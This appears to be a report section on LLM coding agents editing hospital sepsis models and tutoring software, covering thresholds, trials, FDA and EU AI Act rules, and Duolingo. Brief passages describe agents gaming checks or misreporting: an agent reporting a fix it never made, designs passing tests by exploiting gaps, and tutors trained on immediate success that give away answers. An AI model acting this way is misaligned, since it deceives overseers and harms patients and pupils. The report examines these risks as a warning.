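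When Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, the health news site STAT reported that it relied less on clinicians' antibiotic orders, which had let the old version "predict" sepsis that a doctor already suspected. STAT also reported that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Hospitals still have to choose their own threshold for version 2, since two health systems needed very different ones to catch the same share of cases.

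The Michigan figures show why an agent can't make that choice by maximising a score. The example below compares the Michigan threshold with a hypothetical lower one, with 50% sensitivity and 70% specificity, for 10,000 patients, 700 of whom have sepsis.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 33% | 50% |
| Specificity | 83% | 70% |
| True alerts | 231 | 350 |
| False alerts | about 1,580 | 2,790 |
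| All alerts | about 1,810 | 3,140 |
| Missed cases | 469 | 350 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 12.8% | 11.1% |

AgentScore sets its thresholds by maximising Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0.16 at the higher threshold and 0.20 at the lower one, so AgentScore would choose the lower one. An agent told to maximise the share of alerts that are true would choose the higher one. Neither measure accounts for the consequences of a missed case or a false alert.

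The lower threshold finds 119 more cases at the price of about 1,209 more false alerts, or roughly ten for each extra case. Let $w$ be the harm of one false alert as a fraction of the benefit of one true alert. The net benefit is then

$$\text{true alerts} - w \times \text{false alerts}.$$

| Value of $w$ | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 152 | 211 | Lower threshold |
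| 0.12 | 41 | 15 | Higher threshold |
| 0.20 | −85 | −208 | No alert |

The best choice depends on $w$, which the model's data can't determine. The value of $w$ depends on how many nurses are on duty, what they stop doing to answer an alert, and how much harm unnecessary antibiotics do.

The response rate also falls as alerts increase. Suppose clinicians act on 60% of alerts at the higher threshold but only 35% at the lower one. They would then act on 139 true alerts in the first case and about 122 in the second, so the more sensitive setting would help fewer patients. Clinicians would act on more true alerts at the lower threshold only if their response rate stayed above about two-thirds of its level at the higher one.

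A true alert is also useless if the patient is already getting treatment. At Michigan, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about 7% of all sepsis cases. In the example, the same share would be 50 of the 700 patients, or about one in every 36 alerts. An agent can calculate these figures for every possible threshold, but clinicians and managers should choose which one to use. They should write down how many alerts per shift they are willing to accept before they see which model performs best.

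### A silent trial and what comes after it

In a silent trial, a model scores real patients as they arrive, but clinicians don't see the scores. This can reveal problems that tests on old records miss. For example, a database may list a blood test result under the time when a nurse took the sample, although the result came back three hours later. A model trained on those records seems to give early warning, but in live use the result isn't available when the model makes its prediction.

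The hospital should settle the model version, the alert threshold and the definition of sepsis before the trial starts. Reviewers who can't see the model's scores then decide from the charts which patients had sepsis. The main results are the number of alerts per ward and shift, the share of sepsis cases caught in each hospital and patient group, the time between the alert and the first antibiotic, and the share of scores with missing inputs. The trial needs enough sepsis cases as well as enough patients, because with 100 cases and a measured sensitivity of 50%, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

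If the agent edits the model during a silent trial, the new version needs its own results. A silent trial reduces the effect of alerts on treatment, and therefore on the labels, but does not remove it if an older alert is still active.

A silent trial can't show whether an alert helps patients, because clinicians don't see it. The next stage is to show the alerts on a few wards, with extra staff watching and a named person who can switch them off. The hospital measures how often clinicians respond, how soon patients with sepsis get antibiotics, how many patients without sepsis also get antibiotics, and whether care for other patients gets worse. If that goes well, a larger trial can randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to start using the alert earlier or later. Randomizing individual patients works less well because the same nurses would care for both groups, and what they learn from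 the alerts would affect how they treat everyone. The larger trial should measure deaths and organ failure rather than the model's accuracy.

These stages take months, and an agent can produce a hundred new versions in a week, so a hospital can't put every version through them. It could let the agent search for better versions using past records, then put only one candidate through the stages. A routine retraining that leaves the inputs, purpose and alert load nearly unchanged might need only a silent trial and close monitoring after release.

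### American rules on changing a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates changes to hospital software that counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts decision-support software if it does not analyse medical images or signals, works with ordinary medical information, supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, and lets that professional independently review the basis for them.

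The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. But an urgent alert may not meet the fourth condition, because the clinician may lack time to review the basis for the alert. A sepsis alert is therefore more likely than a proposed addition to an order set to count as a device. The FDA authorised one sepsis prediction tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, as a device in 2024.

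A manufacturer may need new FDA authorisation before it makes a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan lets it get approval for certain changes in advance. The plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications specifies each planned change. For a sepsis model, it might be retraining every six months with the same inputs and the same kind of output.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed pass marks and release the update, including how it will inform users.
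- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow it without another submission. The manufacturer can't do this if a change misses a pass mark or falls outside the plan's description.

### The EU AI Act on modified systems

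The EU AI Act also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. Many AI medical devices are high-risk systems under the Act, so the provider, usually the company that sells the device, must have it assessed against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

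A hospital that makes a substantial modification to a system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This could happen if the hospital's own agent rewrites a vendor's sepsis model, even if staff regard the edit as local maintenance.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on sale by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so an agent's redesign could bring an old alert under the Act. In the meantime, the separate EU law on medical devices applies and has its own rules on changes.

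### Whether an agent's edits fit a plan made in advance

A change plan must list changes in advance, but the main reason to use a coding agent is that it can try changes nobody listed. Some of the agent's edits still fit such a plan.

| Agent's edit to a sepsis model | Can a plan describe it in advance? |
|---|---|
| Retrain the same model on newer records | Yes, with fixed rules for the data and fixed pass marks |
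| Move the threshold within a stated range | Probably, if the plan also limits the number of alerts |
| Add an input from a named list | Perhaps, if the protocol tests late and missing values |
| Replace the architecture with whatever scores best | Hardly, because nobody can assess the risks of an unknown design |
| Redefine sepsis, or use the model for children | No, because the product's purpose or population changes |

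The FDA expects a manufacturer's plan to describe specific modifications, not to permit any edit that passes a demanding set of tests. An impact assessment can't cover the risks of a design nobody has thought of yet. Passing the tests is also weaker evidence when an agent has tried hundreds of designs, since some will pass by luck or by exploiting a gap in the tests. Offline tests also can't measure how clinicians will respond to the alerts. A manufacturer could reasonably argue for a broader plan for small changes that leave the outputs almost the same, because the model affects patients through its alerts, regardless of who wrote the code or how.

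Under these rules, the agent can explore any design on past records, as long as it can't freely release what it finds. When it has a candidate, people freeze the code, and a program outside the agent's control compares the candidate's inputs, labels, population and threshold with the plan. If the candidate is within the plan, it goes through the protocol. Otherwise, it needs a regulatory review before patients are exposed to it, and the manufacturer has to decide whether the expected benefit is worth the effort.

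Using an agent may also change the second part of the plan, the protocol. If the FDA authorised a protocol in which engineers retrain the model with a fixed script, replacing the script with an agent changes the protocol, even if the agent only retrains the model. Switching the agent to a new language model could also change the protocol, because the new model may make different choices from the same records. A manufacturer that wants to use an agent under a plan should therefore have the agent write the retraining script once, then check and freeze the script and run it without the agent.

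## Changing tutoring and course systems

A limited search found no published case in which an LLM coding agent changed a learner model, the choice of exercises, the hints or a course recommender for real students. The search did not cover Khan Academy, so an example may exist there. Tutoring chatbots are common, but they talk to students and do not change the system's code. The closest example in production is at Duolingo, where coding agents edit the software around the lessons.

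### What coding agents do at Duolingo

Duolingo, a language-learning app, passed 50 million daily users in 2025 (Duolingo, 2026). IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn* describes Birdbrain, a learner model that helps fit lessons to each user. Duolingo describes using coding agents for more routine work. Its *Agentic workflows* lists agents that launch or shut down an experiment, remove old feature switches and edit cloud settings. An employee starts the agent from an internal list, and the agent copies the code, changes it and can open a pull request.

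When an experiment ends, the code still contains the winning version, the losing version and the switch between them. If a coding agent removes the switch and deletes the wrong version, every learner gets the losing one, and the team can no longer use the switch to undo the mistake. Duolingo's first coding agent removed these switches. It ran on a separate machine and assigned each pull request to a person, but Duolingo admits that the requests initially went out with "no real validation".

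Duolingo has since built tests that inspect the agent's edits as well as its report. One test requires the agent to add a missing import, change only one file and leave the existing tests enabled. Another fails an agent that reports a fix but has changed nothing. These tests cover code quality, but a correct edit can still result in poor teaching.

Duolingo also uses a bot that rates the risk of each pull request. In the company's own account, *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI*, Deitke (2026) credits the redesigned review process with cutting the time to merge from 18 hours to 12 without a rise in defects. Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, was more cautious in April 2026, saying that AI-written code can be hard to debug and that the company will need engineers for a long time (Fortune, 2026).

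### Tests on past data and results from classrooms

Coding agents could search for better learner models as they do for better rankers. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits programs, to find programs that predict behaviour. This is the same kind of nested search as at YouTube. In a tutor, the outer search might add forgetting to the learner model or give multiple-choice questions their own guess rate. However, the study was about strategic behaviour and did not use the resulting programs to teach anyone.

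Language models have also written the list of skills that a learner model tracks. *Automated Knowledge Component Generation for Interpretable Knowledge Tracing in Coding Problems* (2025) uses such a list to predict students' performance on programming problems. A generated list can fit the data but misrepresent the subject. If an agent merged adding and multiplying fractions into one skill, a pupil could pass by multiplying correctly without ever practising adding.

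Replacing the learner model with a language model looks like a poor choice so far. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with deep knowledge tracing, a neural network that predicts a student's next answer. Deep knowledge tracing reached an AUC of 0.83. The language model's AUC was 6% lower even after nearly 198 hours of extra training, and it sometimes moved its mastery estimates in the wrong direction. A newer model might do better, but it would probably still cost much more to run.

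Other kinds of system have been tested in classrooms. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 88 studies of language-model tutors, of which 77 assessed the quality of the teaching but only 34 measured an outcome for the learner or the task. It also describes a five-month high-school trial in which students did better on an unassisted final exam when a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose the order of their exercises than when the order was fixed. The trial did not test an algorithm that rewrites the tutor.

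### How one number changes every pupil's workload

Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, the learner model in the algebra tutor described at the start, uses four numbers for each skill: the initial probability of mastery, the slip rate $s$, the guess rate $g$ and the learning rate $t$. Let $P$ be the current estimate that the pupil knows the skill. A correct answer changes it to

$$P' = \frac{P(1-s)}{P(1-s)+(1-P)\,g},$$

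and an error changes it to

$$P' = \frac{P\,s}{P\,s+(1-P)(1-g)}.$$

The pupil may also have learned something from the attempt, so the model then adds

$$P_{\text{next}} = P' + (1-P')\,t.$$

Suppose initial mastery is 0.3, slip 0.1, guess 0.2 and the learning rate 0.1. After one correct answer, $P'$ is $0.27/(0.27+0.14) = 0.66$, and the learning step raises it to 0.69. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for the case where an agent has raised the guess rate to 0.4.

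| Correct answers in a row | Estimate with guess 0.2 | Estimate with guess 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.542 |
| 2 | 0.919 | 0.754 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.886 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.951 |

With a mastery threshold of 0.95, a pupil who makes no mistakes now needs four problems per skill instead of three, and a pupil who gets only the third problem wrong needs seven instead of five. If a course has 60 skills and each problem takes two minutes, the edit adds two hours of work for even the most accurate pupils.

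The edit can still make the model more accurate. The model predicts that a pupil gets the first problem right with probability $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7g$, where $g$ is the guess rate. This is 41% with the old guess rate and 55% with the new one. If 55% of pupils in the logs got the problem right, the edit lowers the average squared error on it from 0.267 to 0.248, so an agent that tests the edit on past data would keep it.

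But raising initial mastery to 0.5 and leaving the guess rate at 0.2 also predicts 55%, and pupils then need only two correct answers to pass. Both edits fit the first answers equally well, but the higher guess rate gives pupils twice as many problems. Later answers can help decide between the edits. Among pupils who got the first problem right, the model predicts that 67% will get the second one right with the higher guess rate, and 79% with the higher initial mastery.

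The longer requirement may be justified. If pupils who don't know the skill really guess right 40% of the time, 6.4% of them would get three in a row by luck and 2.6% would get four. Teachers should decide whether that reduction is worth an extra problem for everyone else, so the agent should replay the logs under both versions and report the change in problems per pupil alongside the change in accuracy.

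### Why evidence about learning comes slowly

A tutoring system can measure within seconds whether a pupil got the next problem right, but it takes weeks to find out whether the pupil can still do the algebra, and the early result can be misleading. If an agent groups the exercises so that ten problems of the same kind come in a row, pupils will probably get more of them right, because they can repeat the method they have just used. They may do worse on a mixed test a month later, when they have to choose the method themselves.

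Hints have the same problem, since a hint that gives away the answer raises the success rate immediately. Adak and colleagues describe simulations in which training a tutor to raise immediate success made it reveal more solutions. They also cite a tutoring system that held students' attention better than reading did but had no significant short-term advantage in learning.

A trial with four weeks of practice and a test six weeks later takes ten weeks. At most four such trials fit one after another into a 40-week school year, far fewer than an agent could propose.

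School trials also need more people than the headcount suggests, because pupils in a class share a teacher and a timetable, and their results resemble each other. The intraclass correlation measures this. It is the share of the variation in results that lies between classes rather than within them. If a trial assigns whole classes of $m$ pupils and the correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the result grows by the design effect,

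$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If a trial has 1,000 pupils in classes of 25, and outcomes within a class have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 5.8. The pupils then give about as much information as 172 independent ones. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, the trial can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 if the pupils were independent. Detecting smaller differences requires more classes. Bigger classes would hardly help, because at this correlation a class never gives more information than five independent pupils.

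In this example, an agent that ignores the classes would underestimate the standard error by a factor of 2.4 and report a significant difference between two identical versions about 42% of the time, instead of 5%. The analysis code should therefore specify the unit of assignment, along with the main metric, before the trial.

### Experiment platforms built for schools

UpGrade, an open-source A/B testing platform from the software company Carnegie Learning, can assign versions by class, teacher or school. *A Progress Report & Roadmap for A/B Testing at Scale with UpGrade* (2021) gives two reasons for doing so. Teachers don't have to keep track of which pupils have which version, and pupils are less likely to feel unfairly treated when they compare screens. The experimenter also sets rules for cases that ordinary A/B platforms handle badly, such as a pupil moving between classes with different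 versions.

UpGrade relies on an up-to-date class list. If it gets the list from the teaching software, the list changes only when a pupil logs in, so an outdated entry could exclude other pupils in the class from the experiment. Someone should check for outdated entries before an agent attributes a drop in enrolment to its edit.

E-TRIALS is a free tool for randomised trials (*E-TRIALS*, 2025). It runs on ASSISTments, a mathematics platform with about 500,000 students, according to IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education. Researchers can compare hints, worked help or the problems themselves. Studies arranged with particular teachers need approval from an ethics board and a public plan registered in advance (E-TRIALS, *Deploy your RCT independently*). These trials usually assign individual students, which avoids most of the design effect because both versions appear in the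 same class. Individual assignment suits an edit to a hint or a guess rate better than a new teaching method, which classmates and teachers would notice.

*Exploring Common Trends in Online Educational Experiments* pools 50 trials on ASSISTments with 30,408 students. Some students took part in several trials, so the total was 50,752 participations, or about 1,015 per trial. A trial of that size with two equal arms can detect a difference as small as about 0.18 standard deviations, so most small edits by an agent would appear to have no effect.

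On either platform, an agent could draft the versions, prepare the settings and collect the results. A person would still have to obtain the approvals and take responsibility for the plan. In Adaptive Experiments, a project that connects UpGrade to bandit algorithms, people instead define the versions, and the algorithm assigns more pupils to the one that is doing better. But an algorithm that updates in real time needs immediate results, which usually means pupils' success on practice problems. It could assign most pupils to the version with the most generous hints long before anyone tests what they remember.

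### Simulated students as a test bed

Simulated students could remove the wait, since a program can send 10,000 of them through a course overnight and repeat the run with one setting changed, without harming anyone. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) reviews systems in which a language model plays a student with a profile and a memory of earlier lessons. The best evidence for these systems is that some of their predictions have been checked against real students' answers.

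The main difficulty in using a language model to simulate a weak student is that the model can solve nearly every question in a curriculum. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) therefore uses a program, rather than the model, to decide whether each answer is right. The simulated student has a probability of mastering each piece of knowledge, and the program draws at random using those probabilities. If a problem needs three pieces and the student has an 80% chance on each, the answer is right 51% of the time. The language model then writes an explanation to match.

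This makes the errors more believable, but someone still has to supply the probabilities and specify how teaching changes them. If a team simulates pupils with a guess rate of 0.2, a tutor that assumes 0.2 will fit them best, even if real pupils guess at a different rate. An agent that edits the tutor over many rounds may also learn to exploit the simulator. Adak and colleagues warn that this can reward a tutor for the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

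A review of work from 2010 to 2019, which Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues cite, found that almost half of the studies did not formally validate their simulations. Testing of newer systems can also be limited. *IntelliCode* (David and Ghosh, 2025) describes a programming tutor in which six agents propose updates to a record of each learner's mastery. David and Ghosh tested it on ten simulated learning trajectories. Tasks with hints had a success rate of 89.1%, against 52.4% overall, but a simulated learner that follows a hint hasn't necessarily learned anything. David and Ghosh acknowledge that the simulations can't replace studies of people.

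Simulated students are useful for finding broken software, such as a topic that never comes up or a threshold that even a perfect student can't reach. Before using them to choose between two ways of teaching, a team should check whether they can predict the results of completed trials. If the simulation were tested on 50 past trials with clear winners, its predictions would have to be right in at least 32 to be convincingly better than guessing.

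### Fairness between pupils and changes in mid-course

The same edit can add much more work for some pupils than for others. In ASSISTments' Skill Builders, pupils work until they get three problems in a row right, according to E-TRIALS's *Resources and contact information to get started developing an RCT*. If an agent raised this to four, a pupil who answers 70% of problems correctly would typically have more extra problems to do than one who answers 90% correctly. This could happen even if both know the skill, perhaps because the first is still learning the language of the questions.

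| Pupil's rate of correct answers | Average problems for three in a row | Average problems for four in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 70% | 6.4 | 10.5 |

The edit adds 1.5 problems for one pupil and more than four for the other, though both have already mastered the skill. An average over the whole school would hide this.

Checking for it by ethnicity, income or disability is difficult because American privacy law protects those records. The UpGrade roadmap notes that researchers can use public data on whole schools instead, though this reduces statistical power. A team can at least compare pupils by their earlier results, which the tutor already has. IntelliCode's evaluation plan, for example, compares learning gains across proficiency levels. Language-model hints need a separate check, since Hooshyar and colleagues cite research that found gender bias in these models' feedback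 to students.

Changes in the middle of a course create another kind of unfairness. If a pupil passed a skill with an estimate of 0.98, that estimate would fall to 0.89 if the guess rate rose to 0.4. If the tutor recalculates old estimates, it may reassign work the pupil has already finished. If it doesn't, pupils who started a week later have to do more than their classmates for the same credit. It is better to save the model version with each estimate and start the new version with the next unit or term. A serious fault, such as a threshold that nobody can reach, should be fixed at once, and the pupils it held back should get credit.

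Mistakes in a course recommender are even harder to correct. After the enrolment deadline, restoring the old version doesn't help a student who is in the wrong course. The logs also contain grades only for the courses that students took. Such a system should be updated between enrolment periods, after advisers have compared the new version's suggestions with the old one's.

### Consent, student data and the EU AI Act

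In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) protects student records. The UpGrade roadmap explains that general research on individual pupils' records needs approval from an ethics board, parents or both, while a school can share records with a software company under an explicit agreement. COPPA generally requires parental consent before an online service collects personal information from children under 13.

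If a school lets a coding agent read pupils' records, the school's agreement should also cover the company that runs the agent's language model. IntelliCode removes personal details before its agents read anything. For some work, an agent doesn't need to hold the records. In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, Zhang, Baker and Heffernan (2026) used a newer ASSISTments dataset to recheck earlier findings about learner models. They present the work as a proof of concept for SafeInsights, a research service designed to protect students' privacy.

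Hooshyar and colleagues describe school education as a high-risk domain under the EU AI Act. The Act's list is narrower than that, because it names particular uses in education and vocational training:

- deciding on admission or access, or assigning people to institutions;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
- assessing the level of education that a person will receive or can access;
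- monitoring students for forbidden behaviour during tests.

A mastery tutor in a school probably falls under the second use because its estimates decide what a pupil does next. A recommender that places students in basic or advanced courses may fall under the third, but one that only suggests optional courses might not be on the list. A language app that an adult uses at home is probably not on the list, because the list concerns educational institutions. The December 2027 start date and the rules on substantial modification, described for hospitals, also apply here.

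The Act also forbids some changes that an agent might propose to raise engagement. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer students' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. An agent working for a school in the EU therefore can't add a webcam feature that detects boredom from students' faces, though the tutoring system may still offer an easier problem after several wrong answers.
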